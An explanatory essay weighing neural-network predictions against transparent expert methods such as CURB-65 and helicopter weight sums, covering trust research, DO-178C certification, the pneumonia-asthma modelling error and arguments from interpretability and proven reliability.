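# Neural-Network Predictions in Medicine and Aviation: When to Trust Them and When to Prefer an Expert's Manual Method

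## What a neural network predicts, and what the manual alternative is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from examples rather than chosen by a person. In medicine, networks estimate a patient's risk or look for disease in a scan. In aviation, researchers have built them to recognise runways, avoid collisions and estimate how long a part will last, although *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft did not yet carry any. Both fields made many of these predictions long before neural networks, often with written procedures simple enough to check on paper. Clinicians and engineers now have to decide whether to act on the network's prediction or the procedure's. When lives depend on the result, some people accept only a method that a person can follow. Others would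 use whichever method has proved most reliable, and a third group would allow networks only within limits that engineers have set and tested.

### From inputs to a score

A neural network consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear functions between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. For a yes-or-no question, the last step is usually the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

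A toy case shows what this does to the meaning of a weight. Doctors sometimes compare the blood pressure in a patient's two arms, because a large difference can be a sign of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Suppose a network receives the left-arm pressure L and the right-arm pressure R, in tens of millimetres of mercury, and has these (invented) weights:

- first unit: u = max(0, L − R)
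- second unit: v = max(0, R − L)
- score = sigmoid(1.5u + 1.5v − 3)

A patient with a pressure of 140 in the left arm and 120 in the right scores 0.50. If the left-arm pressure rises to 160, the score rises to 0.95. Another patient, with 120 in the left arm and 140 in the right, also scores 0.50, but if this patient's left-arm pressure rises by the same 20 points, the score falls to 0.05. The left-arm pressure has a weight of +1 in one unit and −1 in the other, and a doctor can't tell from either weight whether a high left-arm reading is a bad sign, because the two units together measure the gap between the arms. This example can be worked out by hand, but real networks can have millions of weights, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats matching trained weights to particular functions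 as practically impossible.

Training finds the weights by repeated correction. Developers usually start with random values, run an example whose outcome they know, and express the error as a number. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight to lower it. Suppose the first patient above did have a torn aorta, so the score of 0.50 was too low. Raising the weight on u from 1.5 to 1.6 lifts the score to 0.55, which reduces the error. Training repeats such corrections across all the weights and many examples. The corrections serve only to reduce the error, and they use no medical or aeronautical knowledge unless the developers add it.

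The toy network also produces an output when its inputs make no sense. If both cuffs have come off and read zero, it gives a reassuring 0.05. If only the right one has slipped, it gives more than 0.999. Thacker, Twining and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Issues Regarding Uncertainties in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe networks as a form of extrapolation that generates an output for any input, including one unlike anything in the training data. They add that the usual score does not show how much training data supports it. Percentages calculated from plain counts have the same defect. Three sick patients out of three and three hundred out of three hundred both come to 100%, but only the second figure deserves much trust.

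Luettig and colleagues encountered this problem with real hardware. Their network identifies the colour of an LED from its electrical behaviour, so that an aircraft's computers can determine which lamp is on which connection. They trained it on 20 LEDs in each of four colours, with 20 measurements per LED, and it classified the training and validation data perfectly. Then they tested it on motors and empty connections. Its output had to be one of the four colours, so every classification was wrong. It could still have reported low confidence, but it was mostly 100% confident in these wrong classifications.

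A subtraction on paper goes wrong with a missing cuff too. But the person doing the subtraction is looking at the zero.

### What counts as a manual method

A manual method is a procedure that experts in the field have devised and that a person can follow and check step by step. It still counts as manual if a computer runs it.

CURB-65 is a typical bedside score that doctors use to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point each for new confusion, blood urea above 7 millimoles per litre, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure (under 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic) and an age of 65 or over. A confused 71-year-old with a urea of 8, a breathing rate of 24 and a pressure of 118 over 70 scores three, which doctors generally treat as severe. If a colleague thinks the patient is hard of hearing rather than confused, both doctors know that their disagreement changes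 the score by one point.

The aviation counterpart is adding up a helicopter's weight before a flight. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so the figure comes from adding the basic empty weight, crew, fuel and payload (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*). For example, a helicopter with a limit of 2,250 kg might have an empty weight of 1,300 kg and carry an 85 kg pilot, 320 kg of fuel, and 410 kg of passengers and luggage, for a total of 2,115 kg. Another passenger and bag, weighing 140 kg together, would bring the total to 2,255 kg, and the pilot could see both that the helicopter was too heavy and what to leave behind. But Valot and colleagues, who have trained a network to estimate the weight from flight data during takeoff, call the existing estimate highly conservative and pessimistic.

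Two other methods are easy to confuse with the manual method. One is unaided judgement, as when a doctor looks at a patient and decides on admission without using a score. A network that beats doctors' unaided judgement may not beat the score they could have used. The other is a transparent model that a computer has fitted to data, such as a small decision tree or a logistic regression. Logistic regression is in effect a network with a single unit. Because it has only one unit, each weight shows the direction and size of an input's effect when the other inputs stay fixed. A person can follow a transparent model, but its numbers come from past cases rather than from an expert.

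In practice, fitted models and manual methods overlap. The Apgar score for newborn babies, which the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar drew up in the early 1950s, is entirely an expert's work. But CURB-65 has five items chosen with the help of patient data, each worth one point so that a doctor can add them up at the bedside.

### Measuring how good the predictions are

People regularly use four measures to compare these methods, and an example with ten imaginary patients is enough to define them. In this example, a method estimates a 60% risk of a disease for five patients and a 20% risk for the other five.

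| Stated risk | Patients | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is 50% or more. Sensitivity is the share of sick people who are treated, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who are not treated, here four of six, or 67%. Both depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, doctors would treat all four sick patients but also all six healthy ones.

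Discrimination is the chance that the method ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so it does not depend on a chosen cut-off. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here there are 24 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher stated risk in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the healthy patient is higher in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, an AUC of 0.71.

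Calibration is agreement between the stated risks and the observed rates. It is exact in the table because three of the five patients given a 60% risk have the disease, as does one of the five given 20%. Another method might give the same two groups risks of 90% and 50%. It would rank the patients identically, so its AUC would still be 0.71, but doctors who treat patients at a risk of 50% or more would treat all ten instead of five. A paper that reports only an AUC therefore omits calibration, which a doctor needs to know before acting on a stated risk.

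### Trust, reliance and deserving it

People may not use a method even if it scores well on such measures.

In *Trust in automation*, a review of trust between people and in machines, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Other writers they quote define trust as a willingness to rely, which is closer to ordinary usage. Trusting a machine beyond its capability leads to misuse. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Lee and See recommend trust that matches the machine's capability, which will sometimes mean trusting it less.

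A model is trustworthy if it deserves reliance for a stated task under stated conditions. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) separate trustworthiness from trust, since either can exist without the other. They call trust warranted only when trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether users trust it less. Their example of a failure is a user who trusts a model because its screen looks polished. A large budget may have paid for both a good screen and a good model, so the user may come to no harm, but the trust is still unwarranted because it would persist however much worse the model became. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

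*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) shows that people's trust in a system can change even when the system does not. In the experiment, 116 people reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, with labels from a simulated classifier that was right 47.5% of the time. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the errors first. People with at least a year of university entomology who saw the errors first trusted the system less, on average, than every other group. Novices trusted it more than that group in either order because they could not spot the mistakes. This left them open to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence.

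Jacovi and colleagues see two routes to warranted trust. A user can examine the reasoning and find that it matches good reasoning in the field, or can rely on the model's record in tests that resemble its real use. A manual method offers both routes, but a large network offers mainly the second, which makes the choice of test cases critical. The first route requires knowledge of the field, which advocates of transparency can overlook. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson gains nothing from a simple model of a task that takes expert knowledge. For example, few pilots could say whether urea belongs in a pneumonia score, even though they can check a weight sum.

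### How each field admits a tool

Medicine judges a predictive tool largely by its track record. Clinical validation compares the tool's output with what happened to patients, preferably in hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Stronger studies also test whether care improves when doctors use the tool. A tool can pass validation even if no one can follow how it reaches its results.

Aviation regulators look more closely at how engineers built the system. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011. The US regulator's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017) accepts it as one way of meeting the rules, but a company that chooses this route must follow it in full. Safety engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed, and this determines its design assurance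 level. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. The standard sets no objectives for Level E, as Holloway and Graydon note in *Explicate ’78* (2018), a NASA study of the standard's reasoning.

The standard's central rule is traceability in both directions, meaning that each piece of code must trace back to a written requirement, and each requirement must trace forward to code and tests. This is easy for a program that does the weight sum, since one requirement covers adding the fuel, one line adds it and one test checks it. A network has no such line, because its code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour depends on its learned weights. Aviation's usual check on thoroughness, whether the tests have run all the code, is also of little use for a network. Dmitriev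 and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of a network's code.

Traceability establishes only that software does what the requirements say, and this limit applies to manual methods too. If the requirements for the weight program left out cargo on the external hook, the total would be wrong even with a perfect trace. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C depends on a separate safety process to get the requirements right, and that in many places it doesn't explain why meeting its objectives should be enough.

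How much of the standard a network must satisfy depends on its job. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network whose weights stay fixed after training can meet every objective at level D, because the standard only requires tracing down to the detailed requirements, which the weights stand in for, at level C and above. Luettig and colleagues place their LED system at level D when it is used for the cabin lights and at level A when it is used for the emergency lights.

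## The case for a transparent method when lives are at stake

People who insist on a transparent method can accept that neural networks are often accurate, but they worry about what happens when a network is wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that errors in an opaque model can go unrepaired because nobody can find them. Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations, which a second technique produces after the network has given its output, are too unreliable to expose these errors. Rudin adds that for many problems a transparent model would be just as accurate. If so, a hospital that picks the network for such a problem takes on extra risk without gaining accuracy.

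Rudin would usually replace the network with a transparent model that a computer fits to data, rather than with an expert's procedure. Doctors find it hard to build accurate scores by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items before an algorithm helped. So the argument favours manual methods because people can follow them, but it does not establish how accurate they are.

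### Explanations added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is often a simpler model that imitates the network. Rudin points out that it can't match the network everywhere, because if it did, the hospital could discard the network and use the explanation instead. Suppose it matches for 90% of patients. For the other 10%, the explanation describes a decision the network didn't make, and the doctor can't tell which patients these are.

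An explanation can also match the network's prediction but give the wrong reasons for it. A network might rate a patient as high-risk because of age and poor blood results, while the explanation cites living in a nursing home, because residents tend to be old and have poor results. A doctor who knows the patient is fit might then wrongly dismiss the warning. Heat maps, a common kind of explanation for images, show which parts of an image the network used but not how it used them. For one photo of a dog, Rudin shows nearly identical heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "flute".

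A hospital that depends on explanations of a neural network has two models to troubleshoot instead of one, the network and the model that explains it. An imperfect explanation can still be useful, and Rudin accepts that one would have revealed a network's reliance on the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which describes the X-ray machine and not the patient.

### The pneumonia network

The best-known example of a hidden error comes from a US project in the 1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its aim was to treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable.

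*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 items from each record, including age, blood results and whether the patient had asthma. The team used eight methods to build models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network with about 600 weights, a logistic regression and a set of if-then rules learned from the data.

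The paper reports error rates instead of AUCs. For each model, the team selected the patients rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. Whether they selected 10% of the patients or 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. One of the simplest models needed only nine items and ten numbers. The team calculated that a study would need at least 27,000 patients, and usually far more, to show that any model differed reliably from logistic regression.

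The often-quoted AUCs come from a different group of patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) studied 2,287 people and predicted "dire outcomes", which included deaths, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. On 686 test patients, the best network had an AUC of 0.863, the learned rules 0.851 and logistic regression 0.774. The network's lead over the rules was not statistically significant. Its lead over logistic regression was larger, but the regression had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients and got worse when trained on all 1,601. The team suspected that the way it selected variables caused the drop.

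*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project, which Caruana had worked on, nevertheless rejected its networks. The rule-learning program had produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia at such high risk that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that recommends who can go home would treat asthma as a reason to send patients home, where they would not get the care that had protected them. The 1997 paper had stated the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and for asthmatics this assumption fails.

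The team had trained the network on the same kind of data, so they were sure it had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried about the errors they didn't know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore went ahead only with models they could understand, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

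A better score on the test patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients came from the same hospitals. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk was right about them, so correcting it could only have lowered its score. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the uncorrected model is good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It needs repair before doctors use it to decide how to treat patients.

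### What a transparent model found later

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a model that adds up separate effects:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or a small map that a doctor can look at, with a curve for each of the 46 items and a map for each of ten pairs of items. The sigmoid then turns the total into a probability. A total of −2.2 gives a risk of 10%, which is close to the average. Being 86 adds about 0.35 to the total and raises the risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more and raises it to about 30% or more.

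| Model | AUC for dire outcomes (2,287 patients) | AUC for death (14,199 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.863 | about 0.86 |
| Learned rules | 0.851 | not given |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Additive model with pairs | not given | 0.857 |

The network's figure in the last column is approximate because Caruana and colleagues say only that the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02. On that estimate, the transparent model performed almost as well as the network.

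The model learned the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered its predicted risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the database recorded every rate between 40 and 120 as zero.

A doctor can delete or redraw a suspect curve. But the records cover only people in hospital, so they can't show how much asthma raises the risk for someone at home. The doctor has to supply that number, which makes the corrected model partly a manual method.

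### Why an accurate transparent model may exist

The pneumonia result fits Rudin's broader claim that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful items in a table, such as age or urea. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results to find and correct faults in the data, which is easier with a model people can understand.

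The theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model in a given class with error at most a small amount ε above that of the best model in the class. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, measure its size by the Rashomon ratio, the set's volume divided by that of the whole class.

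Suppose a network in effect admits men over 63 and women over 67 to hospital, and moving these cut-offs by up to three years would add less than one percentage point to the error rate. A single cut-off of 65 for everyone would then be almost as accurate, and any doctor could remember it. If a shift of just six months caused many more errors, the simpler rule would be too inaccurate to replace the network's.

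*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the general version of this argument. Suppose the set of accurate models is large enough to contain a ball, meaning every model within some distance δ of a central one. If the simple models are varied enough that every complex model has a simple one within δ, then the ball contains a simple model, which is accurate because every model in the ball is. A set with room for four separate balls contains at least four simple models. Noise makes the set large. When an outcome depends partly on chance, complex models tend to fit accidents in the training data, so developers have to use simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.

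The proof depends on its assumptions, and in 2018 Rudin qualified the claim with "if this theory holds". In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin and colleagues conclude more confidently that many fields have no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Developers can now check this for some kinds of model. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), algorithms can list the near-best decision trees, scoring systems and sparse additive models for a dataset. Experts could then choose one that makes medical sense, such as one in which asthma never lowers the predicted risk.

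A model that is "simpler" in the theorem's mathematical sense may still not make sense to a doctor. If the tolerance ε is one percentage point, a model could make ten more mistakes per thousand patients and still count as nearly equal. Models in the set can also disagree about individual patients, so the choice among them can determine who gets treated.

Images are a harder case, because a radiologist can't interpret a short list of pixels. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training examples and adds up the similarities. It has been roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it is built on, but while a doctor can see which parts it matched, they can't follow how it calculated their similarity.

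### What doctors have to answer for

A doctor who sends a pneumonia patient home may later have to justify the decision to the patient, a colleague or a court. If the doctor used CURB-65, the notes show which points the patient scored, and a critic can dispute any of them. With a neural network, the doctor can cite its results on other patients but can't explain its prediction for this one.

The same difficulty affects consent. Patients deciding whether to accept a treatment usually want to know why the doctor recommends it for them, and they can sometimes correct the reason. A man who hears that he scored a point for confusion, for example, can reply that his hearing aid was out. A doctor could also be held liable for an error that no doctor could have spotted. Rudin complains that the companies selling opaque models are not necessarily responsible for individual predictions.

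Doctors also have information that the model lacks. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that the choice between home and hospital should take account of whether the patient has family who can help. A doctor can see that CURB-65 leaves this out and adjust for it, and could find the same gap in a network's list of inputs. But the list doesn't show how much the network's prediction already reflects frailty through age and blood results, so a doctor who adjusts for frailty may count it twice.

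Long lists of inputs also make data-entry errors more likely. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 items. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five.

### The right to review in US law

US law gives some weight to whether a doctor can check a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its guidance of 29 January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The software can't analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement instead of directing it. Fourth, the professional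 must be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Urgent decisions don't qualify, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for a review and automation bias gets worse under pressure. Lawyers writing in the *National Law Review* about the 6 January version noted that "time-critical" could cover many health care contexts.

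One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't tell which inputs it considers, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

This is a weaker requirement than Rudin's. The guidance lists AI among the approaches that a developer may summarise, so a network could in principle qualify even if nobody can follow its arithmetic. Software that fails the requirement is not banned, but it remains a medical device that the FDA can regulate. Networks that read scans are devices in any case, because they analyse images. The guidance is not binding. Rudin has suggested a stricter rule for some high-stakes decisions, which would bar an opaque model if a transparent one performed equally well.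 A milder version would make companies report how accurate transparent models are on the same task.

### The aviation engineer's objection

Aviation engineers have a more specific reason to distrust trained weights. For more critical software, DO-178C requires two-way tracing, which lets reviewers confirm that the developers built the intended function and nothing else.

Suppose a programmer testing the helicopter weight calculation added a line that subtracts 50 kg when a door is open, and forgot to remove it. The total is correct in every test with the doors closed. A reviewer who goes through the program will still find the line, see that no requirement asks for it, and have it removed. If a network had learned the same behaviour from its training flights, the effect would be spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes, so the reviewer would have no line to find.

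The rule that treated asthma as protective was an unintended function of this kind. In a list of rules, it was a separate item that a reviewer could question, but no single part of the network contained it.

Testing can't fully replace the review, because tests cover only the inputs tried. Ten sensors with a thousand possible readings each can produce 10³⁰ combinations. Engineers who want to allow networks therefore look for other evidence, such as learning assurance, which documents the data and the training. A transparent fitted model also gets its exact numbers from data, but a reviewer could check each of its curves against a written requirement, such as "asthma must never lower the estimated risk".

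### Somebody has to look

The pneumonia team needed transparency as well as medical knowledge to find the asthma error. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the developers were the first to question the rule, which Caruana thinks takes no background in medicine. The doctors then used their medical knowledge to explain it at the next project meeting. The same doctors were on the project while the networks were being trained, but they could not object to the pattern then because they had no way of seeing it.

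The sceptic's better argument is that doctors could have tested the network. They could enter the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and see whether the predicted risk fell. A team with enough time could repeat this for all 46 inputs. But the results would hold only for the patients they tried, because an input's effect in a network can depend on all the others, as with the two blood-pressure readings in the toy network. The 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs, before counting larger combinations. Reading a transparent model is more useful for finding errors that nobody thought to test for.

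A transparent model is useful only if people read it, and the pneumonia project shows how much they can miss. The rule-based models in the 1997 paper contained between 90 and 427 rules each. The team had readable models in the 1990s and still did not recognise the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the rule-learning program had missed. People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted common sense, but a false pattern that matched doctors' expectations might have gone unnoticed. Reviewers can also delete a true pattern because it looks odd. In the later model, for example, cancer added the most risk for the youngest patients, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to differences between childhood and adult cancers.

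A model can be too large for a reviewer to check fully, even when every part of it is readable. When Caruana and colleagues used their additive method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it matched the best opaque model, with an AUC of 0.78, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients, and recommended sorting the terms in large models by importance because experts could not examine every one carefully. CURB-65 has five items, so a doctor can question all of them before seeing the next patient.

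## The case for relying on proven performance

Doctors can read all five items of CURB-65, but they need records of what happened to patients to know how often the score is right. Some philosophers and doctors think such records are also enough to justify using a neural network. They would rely on it for a task if careful tests showed that it was reliable, even if nobody understood how it worked.

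### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Defenders of this view often compare networks to drugs. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) cites the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works.

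A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed this theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took these supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not.

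The comparison depends on doctors knowing little about causes. Structural engineers understand loads and materials so well that their account of why a bridge will stand is good evidence that it will. Doctors rarely understand a disease that well, so they usually learn more from a trial than from a theory. Adding up a helicopter's weight is more like designing a bridge, so the argument for relying on proven performance is weaker there.

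### The argument and its moral premise

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People are justified in relying on a method for a task if they have good evidence that it is reliable at that task, under the conditions in which they will use it.
2. They can have this evidence without understanding the method, as with aspirin.
3. A less accurate method misses more sick patients or treats more healthy ones, and some of these people die or suffer harm as a result.
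4. Choosing the less accurate method is wrong unless it brings benefits that outweigh this harm.
5. For some medical tasks, a network is more accurate than any transparent method, and transparency brings no benefit large enough to make up the difference.
6. Doctors should therefore rely on the network for those tasks.

Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a treatable cancer. A transparent method finds 850 of them and a network finds 900, with the same number of false alarms. If one in five of the missed patients dies for lack of prompt treatment, ten more people will die if the service chooses the transparent method. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" in a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote.

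London accepts that other benefits to patients could offset the loss. For example, doctors who could read the model might find an error like the one about asthma, and correcting it might save more than ten people. But nobody can count the deaths from an undiscovered error, so a comparison based on countable deaths will tend to favour the network.

Rudin would reject premise 5 for most tabular data. The models in the 1997 pneumonia study performed so similarly that the argument gives no reason to choose the network.

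Hatherley and colleagues object to the step from accuracy to lives saved, because a prediction helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is most common among experts in the field and worse when the algorithm seems opaque. In the screening example, suppose doctors act on 98% of the transparent method's correct findings but only 90% of the network's. The transparent method then leads to treatment for 833 patients, and the network for 810. This objection doesn't refute the argument, but it means that a higher AUC is not enough to support premise 5. Researchers also have to compare what happens to patients when doctors use each method.

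### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, which adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine produced it by luck. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, and four sources of evidence can establish that it is. These sources come from *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), which is about computer simulations.

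One source of trust in a program is verification and validation. Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions to the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares them with observations. Validating the dose system would mean comparing its doses with patients' outcomes. Verification is harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody has written down the equations it ought to solve.

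Researchers can also use robustness analysis, in which they build several different models and see whether the results agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one of individuals and one of whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although it affected 5–10% more of the population in the second. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models learn from the same records. In the pneumonia project, the learned rules and the logistic regression both treated asthma as protective, so a doctor who took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

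Developers can also keep techniques that have worked in the past and drop those that have failed. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) gives the example of Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from harming a patient. Doctors would have reason to distrust any new system with the same faults.

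The fourth source is expert knowledge. Specialists choose a system's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but Durán and Jongsma make it central to their account of medicine. They suggest transparency as a further source, although they maintain that the theory does not require it.

Durán's newer version of the argument requires more than a high test score. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to distinguish criminals from non-criminals, and it achieved an AUC of about 0.95. Durán argues that this score gives no reason to believe that someone the network labels a criminal is one, because the network's categories had no connection to what researchers know about crime. This brings his position closer to that of people who demand transparency,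 because someone still has to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the task makes sense, even if they can't interpret the network's weights.

The theory leaves two problems open. Durán admits that it has no rule for how much each kind of evidence should count, so two careful reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same network. Durán also notes the problem of rare but serious errors. A dosing system that is slightly wrong for one patient in a thousand has the same error rate as one that gives one patient in a thousand a fatal dose.

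### Where the drug comparison breaks down

A drug trial stays informative for years because the molecule doesn't change and human bodies keep responding to it in much the same way. But a network's inputs depend on scanners, laboratories and the habits of hospital staff, which can all change within months.

This could easily happen with the pneumonia database, which has zeros in place of normal heart rates. A network trained on it would have no examples of a heart rate of 80. If a hospital began entering the true figures, most of its patients' records would contain heart rates unlike any in the training data, even though the patients themselves had not changed.

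Acting on a network's predictions can also make them false, whereas prescribing aspirin does not change how aspirin works. If doctors had sent asthmatics home because their predicted risk was low, more of them would have died.

Reliability can also vary from place to place. According to Durán and Jongsma, Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was less reliable at a Copenhagen hospital than at a New York cancer centre. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. These disagreements don't prove that the system was wrong, but they do mean that its American results could not establish its reliability elsewhere.

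Some drugs also become less reliable, as antibiotics do when bacteria evolve resistance. Doctors understand how this happens, so they know what to test for. They don't understand neural networks well enough to know which changes in a hospital will make a network less reliable.

Defenders of the comparison reply that hospitals should keep monitoring networks, as regulators monitor drugs after approving them. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the Harvard physician Isaac Kohane argues that people should worry more about a program's false-positive and false-negative rates over time. If those rates are good enough, Kohane would accept using the program as a black box "like the rest of medicine".

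Monitoring is slow to detect a problem when there are few cases. Suppose a hospital sees 50 patients a year with a certain cancer, and its network normally misses 10% of them. Chance alone would produce ten or more misses in only about 2% of years, so ten is a sensible threshold for an alarm. But if the miss rate doubled to 20%, the hospital would record fewer than ten misses in about 44% of years. Pooling results from many hospitals would help if the same fault affected them all, but it could hide a fault caused by one hospital's new scanner. The hospital can also count a missed cancer only after someone discovers it, which may be too late for the patient.

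### The reasons that doctors owe patients

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept the drug comparison for medical outcomes, but argue that doctors owe patients more than good outcomes. Patients want to make, or at least share in, decisions about their own health, and an opaque recommendation leaves some of their questions unanswered. The problem is worse when a network helps decide who gets scarce treatment, because the person who loses out is owed a reason they could at least recognise as relevant.

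In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch see a conflict between two duties. If a network outperforms doctors, doctors seem obliged to follow it. But good care also requires doctor and patient to share information and deliberate together, which is hard when neither knows why the network recommends a treatment.

A recommendation can also contain value judgements that the patient never sees. Durán and Jongsma consider the worry that a system might rank treatments by how long patients live, when a patient would rather avoid suffering. They argue that the problem is the lack of choice, not the algorithm's opacity. The system could list several suitable treatments, and the doctor could explain the risks and side effects of each without being able to explain the algorithm.

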